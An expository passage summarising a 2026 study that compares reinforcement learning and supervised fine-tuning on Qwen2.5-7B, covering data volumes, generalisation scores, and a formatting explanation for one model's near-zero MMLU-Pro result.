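The methods also differed in how much data they used. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse when it used one correct solution per problem, but RL had learned from eight attempts at each. SFT generalised about as well as RL when it was given as many attempts, about 138,000 in total including failed ones. It did better than RL when 90% of the attempts came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one.

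The experiment shows that a model can generalise well by imitation if the examples are varied enough. Larger sets of examples covered more of the rare solution methods, and the trained models used those methods more often on other tasks. However, the best mixture depended on a model that RL had already trained, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT could replace RL.

Some of the gap may also come from formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options, the RL model scored 45.7%, while one SFT model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model probably didn't give its answers in the format the scoring program required.
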